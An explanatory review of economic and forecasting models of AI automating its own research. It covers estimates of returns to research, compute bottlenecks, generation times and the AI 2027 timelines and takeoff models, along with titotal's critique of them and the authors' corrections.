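They consider image recognition the most relevant of Epoch's fields, and its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. The last row is a much rougher estimate, found by dividing the typical yearly improvement in algorithms (28%) by the yearly growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates (about 7%).

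These estimates mostly measure training efficiency. They leave out gains made after the main training run and don't fully count new AI capabilities. Eth and Davidson think each omission could raise r by up to a factor of two, so they estimate r at 1 to 4. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2 because compute was growing during the historical improvements but would not grow during a software intelligence explosion. They conclude that an explosion is reasonably likely, though they aren't confident.

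Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a newer estimate based on headcount at the leading labs, which has grown about 2.4x a year since late 2022. The compute needed to run an AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen about 2.5x a year. Dividing the logarithm of the second rate by the logarithm of the first gives r = 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

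The efficiency figure combines four estimates, three of which are between 2.5x and 3.2x a year. The fourth, only about 1.09x a year, is the part of past progress that Gundlach and colleagues found did not depend on scale. Used alone, it would give an r of about 0.1, which would be too pessimistic because the estimate covers 2012 to 2023, when the field was growing more slowly than the labs have since. Still, an explosion on fixed hardware has to rely on improvements that work at a fixed scale, and the evidence for these is the weakest.

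Tadepalli also lists a 2025 estimate by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of 1.89 for language models, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. Most of the central estimates are above 1. But nearly all of them, like the one from Aschenbrenner's figures, count people as the only input, so the r for labour alone may be lower.

### How many years of progress fit into one

An r above 1 means that progress would accelerate, but it doesn't show how far progress would go. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates this by simulating the period after full automation. It defines full automation as the point when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking at 30 times human speed. Research labour therefore rises 900-fold at the start, while the number of chips stays fixed throughout.

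Their equation includes the compute used for experiments, C:

dS/dt ∝ (L^α · C^(1−α))^λ · S^(1−β)

They set α, the share of progress due to labour, at 0.5. Because C is constant, only half of the research input can grow, and r becomes αλ/β. Their central values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25 give r = 1.2.

S also covers more here than in the earlier models. It doubles whenever an improvement helps research as much as doubling the number of AI copies would, even if the improvement makes AI smarter rather than letting it run on less compute. On this measure, Davidson and Houlden estimate that S has recently doubled every three months.

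The simulation draws four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting speed-up in software progress | 2x | 8x | 32x |
| r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| αλ, the return to adding researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is much smaller than the 900-fold rise in labour because the new researchers duplicate work and share the same chips. In the equation, having 30 times as many researchers speeds progress up by 30^0.3, or 2.8x. A faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work, so making each one 30 times faster multiplies the speed by a further 30^0.5, or 5.5x, for a total of 15x.

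In an earlier survey, five AI researchers gave answers that imply a speed-up of about 10x when asked for an overall figure, and 28x when asked about each source of the speed-up separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8x, noting that weaker AI will already have made some of the easiest improvements.

Their value for r starts from the image recognition estimate and goes through five adjustments:

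| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI smarter | 2.8 |
| AI improves after its main training run too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Hardware never reaches a new scale | 1.7 |
| Researchers use up easier ideas before 2030 | 1.2 |

The evidence for each step is thin. The first adjustment, for instance, is a compromise between small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without this adjustment, the same method gives an r of about 0.6, and progress slows from the start. The step for hardware scale lowers r by less than half, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest the reduction should be larger.

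The ceiling is the best performance that any software could get from a given amount of compute. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first fully automated researchers take 10²⁸ FLOP to train. That is about 10,000 times the lifetime anchor in Biological Anchors, so AI training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning.

They then estimate how far human learning is from the best possible. People see little data for the size of their brains, spend much of their time on things unrelated to their work, and can share what they know only through language. Multiplying guesses for seven such factors gives 4 to 14 OOMs, but they cut the top to 10 in case some factors overlap. Adding 2 to 6 OOMs for catching up with human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 OOMs, or as many years of progress at the recent rate of about 10x a year. They describe this as the input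 they know least about. In the simulation, r falls steadily as S rises and reaches zero at the ceiling.

The results compare progress after full automation with the recent pace of AI progress as a whole:

| Amount of progress | Probability that it takes a year or less | Probability that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

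Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so matching three years of overall progress through software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. They trust these figures to one significant digit at most. To make 30 years of progress in one year, AI would need to improve by 30 orders of magnitude through software alone or move to an entirely different approach.

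When their equations are run with every input at its median, S doubles 26 times in the first year after automation, compared with four times a year before. That equals 6.5 years of software progress at the earlier rate, or a little over three years of progress overall. The pace peaks about 16% above its starting level, because r falls below 1 once S has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling. With r fixed at 1.2 and no ceiling, S would become infinite after 11 months.

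Most of the first year's progress in this run therefore comes from the initial speed-up. Lowering r from 1.2 to 0.7 reduces the year's gain from 3.3 years of progress to 1.7. Keeping r at 1.2 but lowering the initial speed-up from 8x to 2x reduces the gain to 1.1 years. Forecasters debate whether r is above 1 because that determines whether growth accelerates, but the initial speed-up can matter more over a single year.

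### Compute for experiments

Both the starting speed-up and r depend on how well additional thinking can make up for a fixed supply of chips. Davidson and Houlden's equation sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, at exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for an explosion at other values:

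| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |
| σ = 1 | αλ is larger than β |
| σ above 1 | λ is larger than β |

When σ is below 1, the available compute caps research input. Only a negative β would then produce an explosion, and in that case human researchers could have produced one without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

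A σ below 1 can still allow a large one-time jump. In their equation, if labour and compute start in balance and are equally important, unlimited labour multiplies research input by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)). This limit is 2x at σ = 0.5, 4x at σ = 2/3 and 512x at σ = 0.9. At 2/3, the value Davidson used for tasks in the Full Takeoff Model, the starting speed-up could be at most half of Davidson and Houlden's median. At 0.9, compute would hardly limit the speed-up at first.

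Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily compute can replace people, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used much more of it per employee, as we would expect if it can easily replace people. The estimate is σ = 2.58, which would make an explosion possible.

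The second version of the calculation counts experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each operation got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them. This version gives σ = −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

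The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. No company publishes its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, which leaves little evidence of how companies would trade experiments for staff.

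Eth and Davidson answer the compute objection by pointing out that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Whitfill and Wu's second version implies that this doesn't help, because the same algorithms also improve the largest models. The number of full-size experiments a company can run depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, which better algorithms don't change. Eth and Davidson's answer therefore works only if results from small or older models predict what will work on the newest ones.

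There is some evidence that results from small models carry over to larger ones. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Aschenbrenner, Eth and Davidson all expect automated researchers to waste fewer experiments, and Eth and Davidson add that work on methods such as prompting needs little compute. But researchers who tested only small models could overlook improvements that, like the transformer, help more at larger scales.

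Two researchers who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* discuss these limits in a note for METR (2026). They think shortages of data, compute or experiments could each make an acceleration fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The part of the loop they find most uncertain is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as AI improves.

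### The time it takes to train a successor

The feedback equation also treats improvement as continuous. In practice, a company may have to train a new model before it can benefit from many of its researchers' ideas, and the largest training runs take months.

Eth and Davidson expect companies to spend some of their efficiency gains on shorter training runs. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a company could finish in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Davidson and Houlden tested this by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubled, and the probabilities changed by no more than two percentage points.

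That result depends on training time continuing to fall. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. He proves that capability can become infinite at a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. If the first generation takes six months and each one after it takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into a year. If no generation can take less than two weeks, at most 26 fit into a year, and the total improvement in that year is finite however large each step is.

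Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely. Companies can redesign the tools around a model in seconds, but that alone would soon stop helping, and designing better training methods takes months. He expects growth to accelerate while generation time falls. After that, if each generation improves AI by a similar proportion, he expects growth to continue at a fast but constant exponential rate before eventually leveling off.

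This makes a literal singularity less likely without ruling out the forecasts above. If each generation took two weeks and doubled S, software would improve as much in the first year as it does in the median run of Davidson and Houlden's model. Ord notes that even a steady tenfold speed-up would produce a decade's worth of research each year.

Ord also shows that measuring r over a limited period can't establish whether growth will end in a singularity, because that depends on how the curve behaves later. An r above 1 today is only weak evidence about what will happen when AI is thousands of times more efficient.

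### Copies that cannot do the whole job

These models assume that AI research is fully automated, which has not happened. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI that can design and develop its own successor without people is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects fully autonomous self-improvement to arrive at some point, but doubts that it would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

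Part of Naam's evidence is OpenAI's record of research tasks inside the company. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they could complete tasks of about 15 minutes with 80% reliability. Naam estimates that OpenAI's models of that period could handle tasks of around four hours on METR's benchmark of software tasks, 16 times longer. He also cites an Anthropic chart in which AI takes part in or leads over 90% of research tasks but completes none on its own.

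These observations are mainly about when full automation will arrive, not how fast progress would be afterwards. The loop's strength also depends on how much of the research AI does. If AI and people are interchangeable and AI supplies a tenth of the labour, doubling S raises total labour by only about a tenth. With r = 1.2, the loop's strength is then 0.12, and it would need to be about eight times stronger to sustain itself. Naam's figure could therefore be right for today's loop even if r is high enough for an explosion once AI does all the work.

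Another objection is that the feedback equation treats enough weak researchers as equal to a strong one. Tadepalli considers this implausible, because no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than a leading scientist. Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks, as Davidson's Full Takeoff Model does, and lets AI take them over gradually. In this model, an explosion requires AI to become efficient enough to supply a fast-growing workforce and to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that they don't hold research back.

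The return for efficiency, reported earlier as 1.07, has to exceed 1. To estimate the return for taking over tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and earlier work attributes 46% of that growth to software. The lengths of the tasks in METR's tests suggest that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the required 1.

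Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out compute for experiments. The simulations are more useful for identifying which unknown matters most. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

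OpenAI's records give another reason to doubt the 3.45. The calculation uses only the growth rate of the time horizon, so the greater difficulty of real research tasks would not affect it if AI were improving equally fast on those and on benchmark tasks. A horizon that doubles every 131 days grows about threefold in seven months, but Naam reports that OpenAI's results for July were similar to the average for the whole period. Researchers may have given the newer models harder work. But if the horizon for real research is growing slowly, the return for taking over tasks is much lower than estimated from the benchmark.

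### The rising cost of ideas

In 2026, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress had cost more in research spending, according to Smith's (2026) summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* They also estimated an economic model of AI improving itself and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

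In the feedback equation, this means that β is above zero. Every model in this debate already assumes this, including those that predict an explosion, so the finding can't show whether one will happen without an estimate of how quickly the research needed to double S increases. With λ = 1 and r = 1.2, each doubling of S takes 1.8 times as much research as the last. With r = 0.7, it takes 2.7 times as much. A workforce that doubles each time S does can keep up only in the first case.

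Spending data also combine wages with the cost of chips. If most of the increase in spending went to larger experiments, that supports the view that compute is the bottleneck, which automated researchers would not remove. If most of it went to hiring people and outbidding competitors for them, automation would remove much of the cost.

Smith also reports an opposing argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compares AI research to mathematics. Patel argues that in both fields AI can check many of its answers, practise thousands of times and combine ideas from distant areas, which may reveal many easy improvements that people have missed. He estimates that an automated researcher working ten times as fast as a person, without breaks, would do about 50 times as much work each week. This extra work would raise the starting speed-up, and a large stock of overlooked ideas would lower β until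 they ran out.

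## The AI 2027 scenario and its progress multipliers

*AI 2027*, the April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, covers the period when AI does a growing share of AI research and the acceleration once it does all of it. A fictional American company called OpenBrain develops a superhuman coder by March 2027 and superintelligence by December. Two supplements set out the reasoning behind these dates. One forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, and the other forecasts how long it will then take to reach superintelligence.

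### Where the year 2027 came from

The AI 2027 team settled on 2027 before building either model. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains the choice in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026 and recorded earlier that year. When the team started writing in 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2027. He thought AI was already good at most things except long tasks, which require noticing mistakes and changing plans, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training aimed at this weakness might be enough for AGI. He also couldn't find a benchmark that he thought AI would fail to master by 2027.

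By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, but changing the year would have meant rewriting much of the story. A footnote on the scenario's front page, quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, calls its dates "something like our mode", meaning the most likely year, and puts the authors' medians somewhat later.

Lifland describes the supplements as mainly an explanation of the authors' reasoning, though the takeoff model did influence the spacing of the milestones. An error in the supplements weakens the published case for 2027, but the date was never based on the models alone.

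### From time horizons to a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do all the coding in AI research, though it need not be able to choose which experiments to run. The definition also requires that an AI company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

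AI 2027's simpler method for forecasting a superhuman coder extends the trend in METR's time horizon, here the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The horizon was 15 minutes in March 2025, and AI 2027 estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months, a compromise between the seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025 and the 3.5 months since 2024. Jurkovic's median estimate of the horizon needed for a superhuman coder was 1.5 months of work. Lifland's was 10 years, partly because real projects give less feedback than METR's tests.

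They also had to choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance to ordinary exponential growth, 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to one that slows down. If the first doubling takes T₁ and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, n doublings take:

T₁ × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

With T₁ at 4.5 months and d at 0.9, the choice of curve matters more as the required horizon gets longer:

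| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time if exponential | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 9.9 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The model adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better AI systems than they have released. This gives a superhuman coder in mid-2028 for Lifland's 10-year horizon and the faster curve.

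The last step adjusts for AI's help with research. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that algorithms accounted for half of AI progress in 2024. They multiply that half by a progress multiplier, which in Lifland's version rises from about 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. This cuts the wait almost in half. With Lifland's median inputs, the faster curve now gives January 2027 and the exponential one September 2028, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario.

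Lifland put more weight on a second method, which is to estimate when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then add time for each ability the benchmark leaves out. For example, he allowed six months for learning to work without automatic feedback and three for handling large codebases. His median by this method was December 2028. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch used the same method and got 2032. After considering factors outside the models, Jurkovic gave a median of 2028, Lifland 2030 and FutureSearch 2033.

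### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that a superhuman coder is developed in March 2027. It estimates how long OpenBrain's researchers would need to reach each later milestone with no AI help and no additional compute. It then divides this time by the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster software research goes with AI than without it.

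| Milestone | What the AI can do | Human-only time to the next milestone | Progress multiplier | Model's median date | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best coder's job, faster and cheaply | 4 years, with a 15% chance of zero | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best AI researcher's whole job, faster and cheaply | 19 years | 25 | July 2027 | August 2027 |
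| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 95 years | 250 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | – | 2,000 | April 2028 | December 2027 |

The first step takes four human-only years. With a constant multiplier of 5, it would take 9.6 months, and with a constant multiplier of 25, it would take 1.9. The model raises the multiplier exponentially from 5 to 25 as the work proceeds. If the step needs H human-only years and the multiplier rises from m₁ to m₂, the time in calendar years is:

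(H / m₁) × (1 − m₁/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

For the first step, this is (4/5) × (1 − 5/25) / ln 5 = 0.40 years, or 4.8 months. The published median is slightly shorter, at 0.3 years, because it includes the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

The same formula gives 3.6 months for the second step and 1.9 for the third, so 118 years of human research fit into about 10 months. The full simulation has a median of about 13 months, because very long delays are possible at every step and the medians don't simply add up. For the last step, the 80% interval for human-only time runs from 2.4 years to a million, and the date of superintelligence ranges from June 2027 to after 2100. The FutureSearch forecasters expected the first two steps to take longer, with medians of about 0.55 years and one year.

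The scenario's compute forecast gives OpenBrain the equivalent of about 10 million Nvidia H100 AI chips in 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that if 5% of them run automated researchers, the company could have 200,000 copies, which would do the work of 50,000 agents that are each 30 times as fast as the best humans. The takeoff model holds training compute fixed, so it leaves out any progress from new chips after March 2027. The authors list this as a limitation.

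### How the authors chose the multipliers

A superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but people and chips would still limit the pace of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore estimated how much research would speed up if faster coding helped a company make better use of its existing chips. They guessed that concentrating chips on the most urgent project would speed up research by 1.5 to 3x, and that running smaller experiments and wasting fewer of them would each multiply the speed by another 1.2 to 2x. Multiplying their estimates together, along with two smaller adjustments, gave 5.8x, and they settled on 5x.

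For the superhuman AI researcher, the same kind of breakdown gave 417x. Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected this as too high and relied on surveys instead. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work 0.6 times as fast with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4 for frontier research, which depends more on compute, and extrapolated to 0.22 for a 30-fold reduction. A company whose staff worked 30 times as fast would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of work, so its research would speed up by 30 × 0.22, or about 7x.

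AI 2027 multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, then roughly halved the result because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. This gave 26x, and a third method gave 24x. The coder's multiplier of 5 is also in doubt, because it came from the same method as the 417x estimate, which AI 2027 rejected as unreliable.

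Davidson and Houlden's median was only 8x for copies of a company's existing staff. Most of the difference comes from the factor of 2.5 for better researchers.

The higher multipliers depend on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25x, and they attribute a factor of 3.25 to research taste. They define a superintelligent AI researcher as one that exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best and median researchers. Squaring 3.25 gives about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250.

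AI 2027 also uses research taste to answer the objection that slow experiments must limit the speed-up. If an AI chooses experiments that are ten times as informative, research can go ten times faster even if each experiment takes just as long. This requires a lot of room for improvement above the best human researchers. AI 2027 estimates that there is room for at least a factor of 1,000, because skill does not appear to level off at the top of the human range.

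The estimates of human-only time are based on even less data. For the 19-year step, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that people need 10 years of research to build an AI as good as a median researcher and another five to match the best. Total research then rises 1.5-fold, from 10 years to 15. The next gap is twice as large, so total research must rise 1.5-fold twice more, to about 34 years, which is 19 more than the 15 needed to match the best researcher. If matching the best researcher took another 10 years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years instead of 19, and the step would take 11 months instead of 3.6.

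AI 2027's central case implies returns to research (r) of about 4, far above Davidson and Houlden's 1.2. In the AXRP interview, Lifland says the method's biggest weakness is its estimates of how long humans alone would take to reach each milestone, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone for them. Kokotajlo supplied some estimates from his own ideas, and Lifland extrapolated roughly from those to later milestones.

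### titotal's critique of the timelines model

In June 2025 the physicist and writer titotal published a long critique of the timelines model, mainly of the curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2028, whatever its starting value.

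If the horizon in March 2025 had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, AI would have needed another 36 doublings to reach Lifland's 10-year threshold. On the exponential curve, the extra doublings would delay the superhuman coder by 13 years. On the faster curve, the superhuman coder would arrive after 44.8 months instead of 36.9, a delay of only eight months.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from December 2025, defends the curve on the grounds that the doubling time should depend on how capable AI is, not on the calendar. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling, so that the doubling time is back to 4.5 months by the time the horizon reaches 15 minutes. For example, with a one-minute starting horizon, the original formula would delay the 10-year threshold by less than three months,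 but a longer first doubling would delay it by 23 months.

This deals with the absurd result for nanoseconds, but the forecast still depends heavily on d. Raising d from 0.9 to 0.95 lengthens the time to Lifland's threshold from 37 months to 51. The original model allowed no uncertainty in d, and Lifland told AXRP that they had picked 0.9 because it seemed roughly reasonable. He later estimated how hard different doublings would be, without looking at what his answers implied for d. His estimates suggested that the curve speeds up too much at short horizons compared with long ones.

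AI 2027 gives two arguments for expecting time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. The first is that an AI much better than people at every task would succeed however long the task takes a person, so its time horizon would be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches. The second is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks requires a lot of specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires better planning and error correction, which help with all long tasks. titotal doubted the second argument because AI learns from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks.

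The authors conceded that one of their original arguments for the faster curve was wrong and that the others were underdeveloped. They now think they should have given that curve a probability above 45%. Even if they are right that the curve must eventually bend, neither argument shows that it will bend before 2028.

titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past. The progress multiplier fell below 1, as if AI had slowed research down in earlier years, and the faster curve fitted METR's record of time horizons poorly. The authors traced most of this to a bug. They had meant to interpolate the extra speed that AI provides, which is the multiplier minus 1, but their code interpolated the whole multiplier. Halfway from 1.1 to 8.5, the code gave 3.06, whereas the intended method gives 1.87. Going back in time by a fifth of the distance to the superhuman coder, the code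 gives 0.73 and the intended method 1.04.

Fixing the bug delayed the median superhuman coder by about nine months. The faster curve then fitted the past much better, but the exponential curve fitted it worse. The authors call the improvement luck, because they had not checked the model against the past before publishing it.

titotal's last major objection was that many curves fit the same few data points. The critique drew six, with superhuman coders arriving anywhere from within a year to never. The authors agreed with this point. The interviewer for AXRP, Daniel Filan, put a version of it to Lifland, asking whether someone with other intuitions could fit the past equally well and have the horizon become infinite in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland replied that this problem is unavoidable until forecasters find a trend that more of them agree how to extrapolate.

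Because of this uncertainty, titotal advised people not to base life decisions on such models. The authors answered that people have to make those decisions anyway, such as whether to start law school, and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. Lifland still holds this view and considers the critique too dismissive of such forecasting. But a detailed model can make an intuition look better supported than it is, and several of the most important inputs to this model were intuitions.

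### Research that never got harder

The timelines model left out the growing difficulty of research, which was a more serious error than the bug. Lifland corrected the error in May 2025, a month before titotal's critique, after feedback from a reader, Peter Johnson. As AI Futures Project later explained, the model had assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, algorithmic efficiency would grow twice as fast for ever. The authors had not realised they were making this assumption.

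In the interview, Lifland explains the mistake with an extreme case. Suppose an AI could do research a million times faster than people, but the best algorithms were already almost perfect. The AI would make little progress, because there would be little left to find. A multiplier compares research with and without AI at the same moment, so it can't be used to compare research today with research years later, after AI has found the easier improvements.

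Suppose r is 1.2 and research effort grows just fast enough for algorithmic efficiency to rise 3x a year. AI then doubles research effort, and the multiplier stays at 2.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 3.0x | 3.0x | 3.0x | 27x |
| Multiplier of 2, original assumption | 9.0x | 9.0x | 9.0x | 729x |
| Multiplier of 2, research gets harder | 5.3x | 3.5x | 3.2x | 60x |

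In the last row, doubling the effort speeds up growth a great deal in the first year, when the added effort is large relative to all earlier research. After that, growth falls back towards 3x a year. It can stay above that rate only if the multiplier keeps rising.

Lifland and Jurkovic report that correcting this bug delayed the median by 13 months in the time-horizon method and by eight months in the RE-Bench method. The fix and several smaller changes together moved the time-horizon method's median from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The authors' next model, released in December 2025, has an even later median.

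The takeoff model doesn't contain the same mistake, because its human-only times reflect how hard research would be at each milestone. The 19-year figure therefore already accounts for the easier ideas having been used up. Dividing it by the multiplier is valid because both numbers refer to the same stage of research.

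## A model in which slower compute growth slows algorithms too

The time-horizon trend that *AI 2027* extends formed while AI companies were increasing their compute several-fold every year. Whitfill and colleagues model what would happen to the trend if compute growth slowed. In their model, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress. In most forecasts, by contrast, algorithms keep improving at their old pace.

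### From two steady trends to one rule

Let H be the time horizon at 50% reliability, C the compute for training and X the compute for experiments. The model has two equations:

H = F(S × C)

dS/dt ∝ X^λ · S^(1−β)

In the first equation, the time horizon depends only on effective compute, through a function F whose shape the model does not specify. The second is the Jones equation from the feedback models, with compute for experiments in place of research labour.

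Write g for the continuous growth rate of each quantity. The first equation then gives

g_H = γ × (g_C + g_S)

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon when effective compute rises by 1%. The second equation makes g_S proportional to X^λ / S^β. If S grows too fast, ideas get harder to find faster than compute grows, and progress slows. If S grows too slowly, progress speeds up. It settles where the two effects balance:

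g_S = (λ/β) × g_X = r × g_X

If companies also divide their research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, C and X both grow at the rate of the total, g, and

g_H = γ × (1 + r) × g

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled every seven months and compute grew at a steady rate. Since g_H and g were both constant, γ must have been constant too, which requires F to be a power law, H ∝ (S × C)^γ. If F remains a power law, the time horizon's growth rate will stay proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth will halve time horizon growth.

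Algorithmic progress takes time to adjust to slower compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of this adjustment at a matter of months and ignore the delay. If compute growth falls from about 3.9x a year to 2x, the equation implies that half of the slowdown in algorithmic progress takes seven months with λ = 1 and a year with λ = 0.6.

### The slope and the 3.5x estimate

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers trained models of several sizes with nearly the same methods. They inferred most of the models' time horizons from benchmark scores. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

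A single slope for both families accounts for 91% of the variation within them, or 95% after correcting for models trained on more or less text than is ideal for their size. The slope is γ = 0.454, so ten times as much effective compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive, because the evidence comes from two families and the line flattens slightly at the top.

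The slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3x a year, and with γ at 0.454, that requires effective compute to grow 13.7x a year. If training compute grows 3.9x a year, algorithmic progress must multiply effective compute by another 3.5x. The 95% interval for this estimate runs from 1.9x to 37x, and Epoch AI thinks the true rate could be 10x a year or more. Unlike estimates based on loss, the slope-based estimate includes gains from later stages of training.

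This calculation uses only the first equation. It would give 3.5x even if algorithms had improved for reasons unrelated to compute, so the estimate is not evidence that algorithmic progress depends on compute.

### How far the milestones slip

The forecast uses data on OpenAI, which has the longest record of both compute and time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues took the company's 2018–2025 spending on training and experiments from tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They converted dollars to FLOP by guessing which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them. Over those years, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate.

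For the years to 2030, the model uses OpenAI's own spending projections, which the technology news site The Information reported in September 2025. It assumes that spending growth then stays at its 2029–30 rate and that chips keep getting cheaper as fast as before. On this path, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a separate argument for a slowdown. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. OpenAI's stock of compute would reach a trillion dollars around 2030 if the old trend continued, but around 2035 with these delays.

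With OpenAI's projections, AI reaches 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

Whitfill and colleagues don't report the delays for a model with independent algorithms, but a simple calculation can approximate them. The delays they do report are about what the rule would give if compute growth fell to a third of its old rate and the remaining progress would have taken one to three and a half years at the old pace. If algorithms instead kept improving 3.5x a year, the time horizon would still grow at about two-thirds of its old rate, rather than one-third.

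| Milestone | Time left at the old pace when compute slows | Delay if algorithms slow too | Delay if algorithms keep their pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week-long tasks, 50% reliability | 1 year | 2 years | 6 months |
| Month-long tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| Month-long tasks, 80% reliability | 3.5 years | 7 years | 1.8 years |

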